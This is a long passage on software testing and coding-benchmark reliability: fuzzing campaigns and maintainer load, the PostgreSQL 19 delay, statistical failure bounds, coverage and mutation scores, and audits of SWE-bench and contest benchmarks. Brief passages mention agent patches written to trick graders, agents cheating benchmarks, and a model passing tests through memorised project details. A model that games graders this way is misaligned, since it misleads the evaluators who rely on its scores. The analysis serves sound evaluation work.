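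A small counterexample also helps less with deciding how to fix a bug than with showing that there is one. When a fuzzer found a serious bug in how the Z3 solver handles whole-number arithmetic, the solver was clearly wrong, but two Z3 developers exchanged eight comments about how to resolve it. They closed the report, then reopened it a day later because part of the problem remained.

### The burden on maintainers

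In the "Developer Distaste" section of his 1998 paper, McKeeman wrote that engineers at Digital had told him no real person would write such programs and that they had enough real errors to fix. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, on a visit, put one of their complaints this way: "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." The test with 10,000 parentheses probably added to their distaste, because it crashed a server other people were using.

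Paul W. remembers the same complaints, but he also remembers that several times, after the engineers fixed a bug a customer had reported, some of the strange random tests began to pass too. So at least some of the tests that "nobody would write" had exposed faults that customers ran into.

The argument came up again with SMT solvers. By the end of October 2020, the OpFuzz campaign had sent Z3's developers 811 reports, 85 of them duplicates. Keles describes the exchanges that year between Z3's maintainers and the people fuzzing it as heated. *Basic usage*, the manual for the fuzzing tool yinyang, now asks users to reduce a formula before reporting it, to save the developers' time.

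Keles thinks the problem is about to get much worse, because the effort needed to find bugs has fallen faster than the effort needed to fix them. A correct report can be a few lines long, but the fix may take from one line to several hundred, and there are usually many possible fixes. If maintainers always choose the simplest one, which fixes only the reported case and very similar ones, the next search will find another related case, and they may never finish. A good fix has to anticipate those cases, and it is much harder to check than the bug was.

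The record for SMT solvers is more encouraging. Winterer says his group reported 1,825 bugs in Z3 and CVC4 or its successor over five years, and the developers fixed 1,333 (73%). They were evidently selective, fixing only 43 of the 114 performance bugs. But that campaign averaged about 30 bugs a month, while Keles, working with current tools, filed more than 500 in a single month.

### The delay of PostgreSQL 19

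A new major version of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, normally comes out between mid-September and mid-October. The 2026 version was late. Haas (2026), in *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault*, blames the delay on a large number of bug reports from people using language models. Haas is one of the committers, the developers who can change the official code.

Haas compares the changes that developers made between 8 April and 25 September in two successive years. The version in preparation received 724 changes in 2025 and 1,169 in 2026, an increase of 61%. Changes to the version already in use rose from 248 to 433. These counts don't show who found each bug or how, and he admits the committers may have made more mistakes in 2026. The second increase makes that less likely, because many of those fixes were to code people had been using for months or years.

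Models can draft fixes, but Haas says the drafts are sometimes wrong or don't meet the project's standards, so a person still has to review each one. Some of the time this took would otherwise have gone to reviewing the new version. Between 27 August and 15 September, the project removed several large features from that version, including a new way to query data as a graph.

AI had some part in choosing them. *Re: scary patch contest* (Lane, 2026) replies to a message in which Haas had asked Anthropic's Claude to rank the new features by the number and type of bugs fixed since April. The graph feature came fifth, with 17 fixes. The decision was still a matter of opinion. JD, a contributor who founded a PostgreSQL company, wanted to keep the features and postpone the release to spring 2027, because none of his customers were waiting for it. The project's public list, *PostgreSQL 19 Open Items*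 (PostgreSQL wiki), has separate headings for "Non-bugs" and "Won't Fix", which record many smaller judgments of this kind.

The release came out on 19 November (PostgreSQL Global Development Group, *PostgreSQL 19 Released!*, 2026). Haas did not consider a delay of this length a serious problem. He worried more about how the project would find time for new features while working through forty years of old bugs.

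### The argument from security

Keles has doubts about fixing old bugs that no user has encountered, but he accepts that these doubts apply less to security bugs, because attackers will look for those deliberately. A reader of Haas's post adds that attackers have language models too, so a database that was secure enough a few years ago may not be now.

A week before PostgreSQL 19 appeared, the project fixed 52 security vulnerabilities and more than 140 other bugs in one update. According to the PostgreSQL Global Development Group's list, many of the vulnerabilities let someone with an ordinary database account run their own code. Leaving those unfixed because no user had complained would have been a poor decision.

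Keles believes that this argument is weaker for tests of functional correctness, which look for wrong results instead of crashes and memory errors. PostgreSQL's list of vulnerabilities suggests that functional bugs and security bugs are hard to separate. One vulnerability let users read or change rows that a condition should have hidden from them. Another could remove a rule restricting who sees which rows. Both can produce wrong results without a crash, and checking a property or comparing outputs could expose such results. A maintainer often has to investigate a wrong result to learn whether it matters to an attacker, and that investigation is a large part of the work.

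Even security reports can exceed what a project can handle. Li Daili (2026) reports in *PostgreSQL 19 延期发布背后的开源协作新常态* that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices, stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest. This delayed the next version by a few weeks.

Regehr advises people who test other people's software to stop reporting bugs if the ones they reported earlier remain unfixed, and to suggest a fix whenever it is easy. Keles's advice to test during development gets some support from the experience of the developers of Boolector, an SMT solver. They ran their own fuzzer before major changes and before every release, and they report that the outside fuzzing campaigns found no bugs in the code their fuzzer covered.

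## How much does a passed test campaign show?

A test campaign that finds no failures still leaves nearly every possible input untried. But if the inputs are random, we can easily calculate a limit on how often the program is likely to fail.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs that a generator produces. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

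(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A program with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the tests more than 95% of the time. In this sense, p is at most 3/n with 95% confidence.

If the faulty route program returns the wrong length for 1% of queries, 300 random queries have a 95% chance of exposing it. If a million random queries all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about three in a million. That is enough for many programs, but a service that answers a billion queries could still return 3,000 wrong answers.

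The calculation assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as real use. The generator that chose road lengths between 50 and 100 could produce triangles forever without exposing the fewest-roads fault, so its passes set no limit on the failure rate for maps with other lengths. If no input is more than 20 times as common in use as in the tests, the bound is 20 times weaker, and a million passes limit the failure rate in use to 60 in a million. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. A fuzzer's random choices don't reflect that difference.

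The runs must also be independent. A million copies of one query count as a single test, and a coverage-guided fuzzer's runs aren't independent because it builds its inputs from earlier ones. The program must not have been chosen or adjusted to pass these particular tests. If an AI system writes 100 programs that each fail on four inputs in a million, about two will pass a million tests by luck, and the bound will be wrong for those programs.

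Finally, the 3/n bound assumes that the check detects every wrong output. If it detects only a share d of them, each test exposes a failure with probability dp instead of p, and the bound becomes 3/(dn). With a check that detects one wrong output in ten, the bound after a million passes is 30 failures per million runs. A check that only requires a positive number detects none of the wrong outputs caused by the route program's fault, so d is zero and the passes give no bound.

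It is hard to estimate d because it depends on the wrong outputs this program produces, which nobody has seen yet. Freivalds' check for matrix products is a rare exception, because one trial catches any wrong product with probability at least one half. A million passes with one trial each therefore limit the failure rate to six in a million, whatever the fault.

### Very low failure rates

Some software has to meet much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may have to run for ten hours with a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years. By the 3/n rule, showing with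 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

Engineers have tried to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate as developers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs doesn't help either, because the calculation is valid only if they fail independently, and separately written programs often don't.

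Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second. Testers also have to judge every output, which often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful, arguing that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These limits are not a serious obstacle for ordinary software, where one failure in a million runs is often acceptable and a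 computer can do a million runs overnight.

Random testing also can't realistically find a fault that affects only one of the 2⁶⁴ values of a 64-bit number. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was then generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. At that rate, if the whole service tested a single program with random 64-bit numbers, it would take about 5,000 years on average to hit the value that triggers the fault.

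Such a fault matters because real inputs are less random than the test inputs. The one value could be 0, which occurs often, or a value that an attacker has found by reading the code. Testers therefore add boundary values by hand. A coverage-guided fuzzer can also find the value if the program compares the input with it byte by byte.

### Coverage and mutation scores

Many testers have a few dozen hand-written tests rather than a million random ones, or don't know how their inputs compare with real use. They often measure the tests themselves instead.

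Low code coverage is a clear warning, because no test can expose a fault in a line that never runs. High coverage is weaker evidence, because a test can run faulty code and still get the right answer. The faulty route program answers the query from B to D correctly, even though that query can run the same lines as the failing query from A to D. Coverage would also be just as high if the tests never checked the output. Csmith's random programs exposed hundreds of compiler bugs while barely raising the compilers' coverage.

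A mutation score, the share of planted faults that the tests catch, depends on the checks as well as the inputs. A perfect score is often impossible because some planted changes have no effect. For example, if the route program replaces its best route so far only when it finds a shorter one, a planted change could make it also switch to equally short routes. It would still return the right length, so no test of the length could catch the change. Also, d can't be inferred from a high score, because a suite may catch each planted fault with one lucky test even though its checks miss most wrong outputs.

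Researchers have argued for years about whether either measure predicts how many real faults the tests will find. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, judged test suites by how many planted faults they caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was usually low to moderate, according to Never Work in Theory's piece of the same title (2021).

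Early evidence for mutation scores was better. Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Suites that caught more planted faults also caught more real ones, and differences in coverage did not explain this. But Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, later attributed such correlations to the size of the suites.

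That objection matters less when the number of tests stays the same. Canedo based a flight simulator test on published procedures instead of the simulator's own code and added no tests, so the number of tests can't explain the extra planted faults it caught.

### Scores for AI-written tests

The argument matters more now that language models can write tests in bulk, because researchers usually judge these tests by coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the two critical studies with 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had once contained a real bug, and a suite counted as detecting it if at least one test failed on the faulty method and passed on the corrected one.

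When the models had the corrected code, those whose tests scored higher also had tests that detected more bugs. The correlation was about 0.86 for both branch coverage (the share of the program's possible decisions that the tests exercise) and the mutation score. This comparison has only 13 data points, and two of the models account for two points each because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Among suites from the same model, the correlations were weak. A score can therefore help someone choose a model, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular suite will find a particular bug.

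Suite size mattered much less than in the earlier studies. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a model writes roughly as many tests as a method seems to need. In the earlier studies, researchers drew suites of fixed sizes at random from a large pool, so a larger suite automatically covered more.

When the models were given the faulty code, coverage no longer predicted bug detection, even across models. One method was supposed to treat the text "abc" as equal to the same text stored in a different format. The faulty version returned "not equal", and a model given this code wrote a test requiring that answer. Such a test can run every line of the method, yet it passes with the bug and fails once the bug is fixed. Mutation testing doesn't apply here because it requires all tests to pass at the start, and a test that exposes the bug fails.

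An evaluator of AI-written code is closer to this second situation, since they don't know whether the code is right. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but a test that requires the wrong answer can still have the same coverage as one that requires the right answer.

Coverage is also less informative when nearly every suite scores well. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100% while mutation scores varied, and the correlation between the two was 0.11. Longer suites tended to have lower mutation scores.

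An average score can also hide what the tests leave out. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models write tests for 895 complicated Java functions and listed the cases that each function called for. The tests tried both true and false in over 93% of the cases that called for them, but a missing value in only 34.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They scored lowest, at 0.1 out of 1, on checking the code that handles errors. Tests by people also tend to concentrate on normal inputs, but an evaluator who relies on AI-written tests should probably add the missing cases.

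A test suite can even get a high score because its tests are wrong, since every program, faulty or not, fails a test that expects an impossible answer. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on programming-contest problems in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*. They altered test inputs according to fixed rules, ran one accepted program to get the expected outputs, and kept the tests that caught the most wrong programs. The share of wrong programs caught seemed to rise by 11 to 13 percentage points. When they removed every test on which other accepted programs failed or gave a different output, the gain shrank to about two points or disappeared. Two reviewers agreed that about 94% of the inputs in the removed tests were invalid, so most of the apparent gain came from false alarms.

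### Estimating what the tests have not reached

Böhme borrowed methods from ecology to estimate how much fuzzing has missed. Ecologists use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In fuzzing, each input is treated as an animal and the path it takes through the program as its species. If many paths have been taken only once, there are probably others that no input has taken yet.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, estimates how likely the next test is to take a new path through the program. Suppose 1,000 random queries to the route program take 12 different paths, and four of those paths occur only once. The estimated chance that the next query takes a new path is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. This is because, if the same 1,000 queries were shuffled, the last one would take a new path only if it was one of the four queries whose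 path occurs once. The chance of that is 4 in 1,000, and the next query is about as likely to take a new path.

Böhme uses the same number as an upper bound on the probability that the next input fails. Two inputs that take the same path count as different species if one passes and the other fails. If no test has failed, every failing species is still undiscovered, so the next input can't be more likely to fail than to belong to a new species.

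In his main example, a fuzzer ran an image library for 12 hours without a crash. Of 63.6 million inputs, 447 took a path that no other input took, which gives a Good–Turing estimate of seven in a million. By 24 hours the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. If the inputs had been independent, the 3/n bound after 12 hours would have been about 0.05 in a million, roughly 150 times lower than the Good–Turing estimate at that point. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop than for bounding the failure rate. A related estimate put the share of reachable paths found at 78% after 12 hours and 98% after a day, so there was little reason to continue.

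It is also only an estimate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose applying it to reports from users, which would solve the problem of unrealistic test inputs if each report records a real encounter with a bug. The result is an upper bound only on average, though they call it an upper bound. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports was too low in 47% of the samples.

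For coverage-guided fuzzers, the estimate can also be too low because each discovery gives the fuzzer new material to build on, which can suddenly raise the chance of further discoveries. Ten minutes into Böhme's example, coverage was forecast to grow from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers.

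With fully random inputs, the error can go the other way if the tester counts blocks of code instead of whole paths. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which the 100th input is the first to enter a long section of code, reaching about a thousand new blocks. Now 1,021 blocks have been reached by only one input, so the estimated probability of finding something new is 1,021/100, or more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count inputs. Only three of the 100 inputs reached a block that no other input reached, which gives an estimate of 3%. On real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the older method's.

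Even an accurate estimate covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate and the errors the check can detect. If a fuzzer that detects only crashes tested the faulty route program, the estimated risk would fall towards zero while the program kept returning 6.

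## How many wrong programs do coding benchmarks accept?

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks for comparing AI systems. A system writes a program for each task, and the program counts as correct if it passes a fixed set of held-out tests, which the system can't see while writing. The system's score is the share of tasks for which its program passes.

A benchmark's tests can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. Suppose a task asks for the length of the shortest route between two towns. A program that measures the route with the fewest roads will pass if the tests include only pairs of towns for which that route is also the shortest, and this raises the score. If the tests call a function named `best_route`, but the task never mentions that name, they reject most correct programs and lower the score. These errors can partly cancel, so a believable score is no evidence that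 the tests are good.

### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, was one of the most widely used benchmarks in the early 2020s. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that DeepMind researchers read one accepted program from a small model for each of 50 HumanEval tasks and found that 30% of the programs were wrong.

HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus to add more:

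1. ChatGPT reads a task's reference solution and some of the existing inputs, then writes about 30 harder inputs.
2. An ordinary program makes many more by small changes that keep the type of the data, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. EvalPlus discards inputs that break the task's rules. The researchers wrote these rules by hand for 83 tasks, for example that a number must be positive.
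4. It runs the AI's program and the reference solution on every remaining input, and rejects the program if any output differs.

This is differential testing in which the tester assumes one of the programs is correct. The added tests raised the average to 764.1 per task and lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had written one program per task, so about 20 of its 145 accepted programs were wrong. One task was to return the items that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the items and then converted them to a set, which doesn't keep their order. It passed the original tests because its outputs happened to be in the right order.

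The order of the models changed too. ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama had both scored 73.2%, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. With the extra tests, Phind-CodeLlama led with 67.1%, followed by WizardCoder-CodeLlama with 64.6% and ChatGPT with 63.4%.

Liu and colleagues also wrote their own solution to every task, compared these with HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, and found faults in 18 of the reference solutions. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it apply the 30-day limit to every month, so it rejected 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests had exposed this error.

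Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. The researchers chose a small set of about 14 tests per task that still caught every wrong program the other models wrote, and GPT-4 scored 78.7% on it, close to its score on the full set. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on a set of about 11 tests that preserved code coverage, so that set missed most of the errors. Tests that catch other models' mistakes work well on a new model because models tend to make the same mistakes.

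### Patches to real projects

SWE-bench (2023) has 2,294 larger tasks, taken from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and an issue (a user's or developer's description of a problem) and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass tests from the project itself, including some that failed before the developers fixed the issue and others that already passed. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers look for unsuitable tasks, then published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks they had approved. AI companies then used it for about a year and a half to advertise new models.

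Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 accepted patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the project's existing tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

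The researchers then built PatchDiff to compare each patch with the developers' fix. It looks for functions that the patch affects and that the project's tests call directly. It then prompts a language model to write a test that passes on one version of the code and fails on the other. It runs each generated test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests with erratic results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

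One of these patches was for a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when the user switched off automatic simplification. The agent's patch stopped the error by skipping the check whenever simplification was off. The library then accepted points with real coordinates, but it also accepted points with imaginary ones, which it is supposed to reject. The project's tests tried only points with real coordinates.

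In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a model write new tests and ran them on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. Two of the researchers examined every case where the results differed. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong.

Repairing the program that reads the test results revealed nearly as many wrong patches. The program couldn't handle a result that ran over two lines, and in one case it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting such mistakes changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 patches that should have failed. In total, 169 accepted patches were wrong, and 11 of 45 agents changed position in the ranking. The leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the agent that had been second.

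*SWE-ABS*, a later paper by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), searched much harder for wrong patches. It first had GPT-5 write tests for the code around each fix, including lines that the existing tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote wrong versions of the fix that still passed, and a new test to reject each one. This is a form of mutation testing in which a model introduces the faults. The final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 best agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

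| Check on SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches found wrong | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's existing tests | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| PatchDiff and inspection by hand, with existing tests (estimate) | 11.0% | about 6 |
| UTBoost's added tests, on the patches from the SWE-ABS study | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| SWE-ABS | 19.8% | 14.6 |

The agents in the first two rows are older than many of those in the last two. But the two lowest rows describe the same patches, and their results differ by a factor of 20. Finding few errors with one set of extra tests is therefore weak evidence that few remain.

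### When a different result is not an error

The estimate of 11.0% in the table is much lower than the 29.6% of patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix, because such a difference is not always a fault. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

In one undecided case, a plotting library crashed when a user tried to save a figure. The agent's patch left out the figure's link to its drawing surface, so the link was empty after loading. The developers' fix kept the link available. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so nothing in it ruled out the agent's patch, although someone who needs the link after loading would call the empty link a bug.

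The estimate of 11.0% counts only the patches that were certainly wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. More testing would not narrow this range, because judging the undecided patches requires knowing what the users wanted.

SWE-ABS avoids the undecided category by having three language models vote on whether each altered fix is equivalent to the developers' own. The researchers then checked the new tests by hand and, in 53 of the 500 tasks, corrected tests that required some incidental detail of the developers' fix. Excluding those 53 tasks would reduce the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%.

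Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One issue asked the developers of the web framework Django to pass a database password to another program in a different way. Their fix also converts the password to text, but 25 accepted patches don't, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. A maintainer might well reject them for that, but the issue doesn't mention this case. SWE-ABS's figure probably includes other patches that Wang and colleagues would have left undecided.

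### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked mainly for the opposite fault. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes how it selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

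- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch with any other name failed at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked something the issue did not ask for. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three separate issues, but the task described only the third.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

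The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks that o3 found hard, though people have sometimes quoted it for the whole benchmark. A task that rejects correct programs is bound to look hard. Still, about 82 tasks are flawed, which is already 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated 5% to 10%, which was too low.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks or solutions during training. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of them. Given only one task's number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers.

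Contamination makes over-strict tests more harmful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the project's release notes. On such tasks, a model that has memorised the project scores higher than one that solves the stated problem from scratch. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark in February 2026, when the best score had reached 80.9%.

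OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks in several languages. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. An earlier independent audit, posted on the forum LessWrong as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

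In the second OpenAI audit, engineers also chose tests that accept incomplete solutions as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents working with a researcher did so in only 4.1%. Even the higher figure is probably too low. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of the benchmark's tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's reviewers looked closely only at tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and a missing test is harder to notice than one that requires a name the task doesn't state.

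Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how unstated names affect test results. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which tasks build on one another, 25 of 98 tasks had a test that depended on a name or file location that an agent could not have inferred. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Removing the affected tests changed the overall ranking of agents little, so over-strict tests may distort scores more than comparisons between agents.

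### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the developers who look after a project, can judge a patch without relying on tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches from five models as if they were real contributions. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the patches.

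The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers as judges than with the benchmark's tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR summarizes the result by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

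This gap is larger than most of those in the table, but it doesn't measure only incorrect patches. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the issue or breaking other code, and others, which may have worked perfectly, for being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Better instructions might have prevented many of these complaints about style. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

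The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 59.4% because the samples differ. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, while many of METR's 31 patches came from weaker models and were probably wrong. An over-strict test does no harm when the patch it rejects is wrong.

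### Programming contests

Contest problems have exact specifications, which should make them easier to test, but contest websites don't publish all their tests. Codeforces, one large site, cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters. The AlphaCode paper reports that when its benchmark, CodeContests, was built from the tests that could be collected, 62% of the accepted programs examined were wrong.

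They made more tests by altering the existing inputs at random, for example by changing a number or swapping two characters. They had no reference solution that they fully trusted, so they ran 30 accepted solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average rose from about 12 tests per problem to 204, and the share of wrong programs among those accepted fell to 4%. (Another 42% gave the right answers but were too slow for the contest.)

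The new tests introduced false alarms. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems checked, the tests rejected at least one of the correct solutions supplied with the problem. Some problems allow several answers, such as either of two equally short routes on a map, but the tests accepted only one. In other cases, the altered input broke the problem's rules, perhaps by containing a zero where the problem specifies a positive number. Thirty programs can happen to give the same output for an invalid input, while another correct program gives a different one.

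Later projects measure both kinds of error on large collections of contest submissions. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that pass, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that fail. *CodeContests+* (2025) describes a rebuilt set of tests that includes checkers to accept any valid answer when a problem has several. The rebuilt set has a quarter as many tests as CodeContests but classified solutions more accurately.

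*CodeContests-O* (2026) used a model to revise tests repeatedly, with feedback from running known solutions. The resulting tests reject 90.9% of wrong solutions, compared with 81.5% for the original CodeContests, and accept 89.4% of correct ones. The paper reports that adding more tests of the same kind to CodeContests+ helped less. With three to five times as many tests, it rejected about 89% of wrong solutions, but more correct solutions failed.

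The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on the model as well as on those rates. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 9% of those that pass CodeContests-O's tests will be wrong. If only one program in ten is correct, about 48% will be. This helps explain the high figures for AlphaCode, since the researchers let a weak model make up to a million attempts at each problem. The same tests also become more trustworthy as models improve, unless the remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

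*AetherCode* (2025) combines automatically generated tests with tests from experts. For a set of contest problems, it reports that these tests accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one among the solutions collected. A new model can make a mistake that none of those solutions contains, and the tests may not catch it.

### How benchmarks in late 2026 build their tests

Ding also examined four other benchmarks and found that how common unstated requirements are depends mostly on how people build the benchmark. They affected a third or more of the tasks when the task description was a release note or a model's summary of a change, but almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

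For the benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), working engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, each with a reference solution and a grading program. Before release, the reference solution had to score 1, and both the unchanged project and a change with no effect had to score 0. Nearly half the tasks also have trial patches. Some solve the task in a different way, which exposes tests that are too strict, and others are lazy attempts or are written to trick the grader, which exposes tests that are too weak. Graders give partial credit, but a patch must also contain nothing that a maintainer would refuse to merge.

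Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Pigott chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models. OpenAI's audits suggest this is risky, because a task with over-strict tests also looks difficult. The alternative solutions protect against that, but more than half of the tasks have no trial patches of this kind.

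ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, uses an existing program to settle unstated requirements. An agent receives the manual and a working program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. If the manual leaves a case open, the agent can try it on the original. Any difference in behavior is an error by definition, which largely eliminates the undecided cases that Wang and colleagues encountered. This works only for tasks where a finished program already exists.

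An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests. Each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program. The second requirement is weak because a test that fails on a dummy can still pass on most programs with subtle faults. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents 50 new tasks of the same type, with extra checks for duplicate tests, unfairness and ways for an agent to cheat.

Most users of a benchmark see only the scores, and audits can come late. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after it released the benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published ranking should come with an audit trail. The trail would list the faults reviewers found, the requirements the tests assume but the tasks don't state, and the results of checks for contamination. It would also include a second score for each system, based only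 on the tasks that passed the audit.

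## Can language models write the assertions, properties and relations?

A benchmark's developers can check the tests for a hundred tasks by hand, but a team that receives AI-written code every day needs tests much faster. Language models can write test code in seconds, though to write useful tests they need a source of information about what the program should do.

### Sources of authority

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They classify the oracles by source of authority, which means whatever a person could point to in defending the verdict. Their example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. It should return "false" for 1900, because a year that divides by 100 is a leap year only if it also divides by 400. A model might write an assertion that requires this answer,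 and it could have taken the answer from any of these sources:

- **A specification.** The function's documentation states the rule about centuries.
- **The code.** The function returns "false" for 1900, so the model expects "false". If the function wrongly returned "true", the model would expect "true".
- **General knowledge.** The model learned the rules of the calendar in training.
- **A second implementation.** Another program returns "false". This is weaker evidence if the same model wrote that program, because the two may share a mistake.

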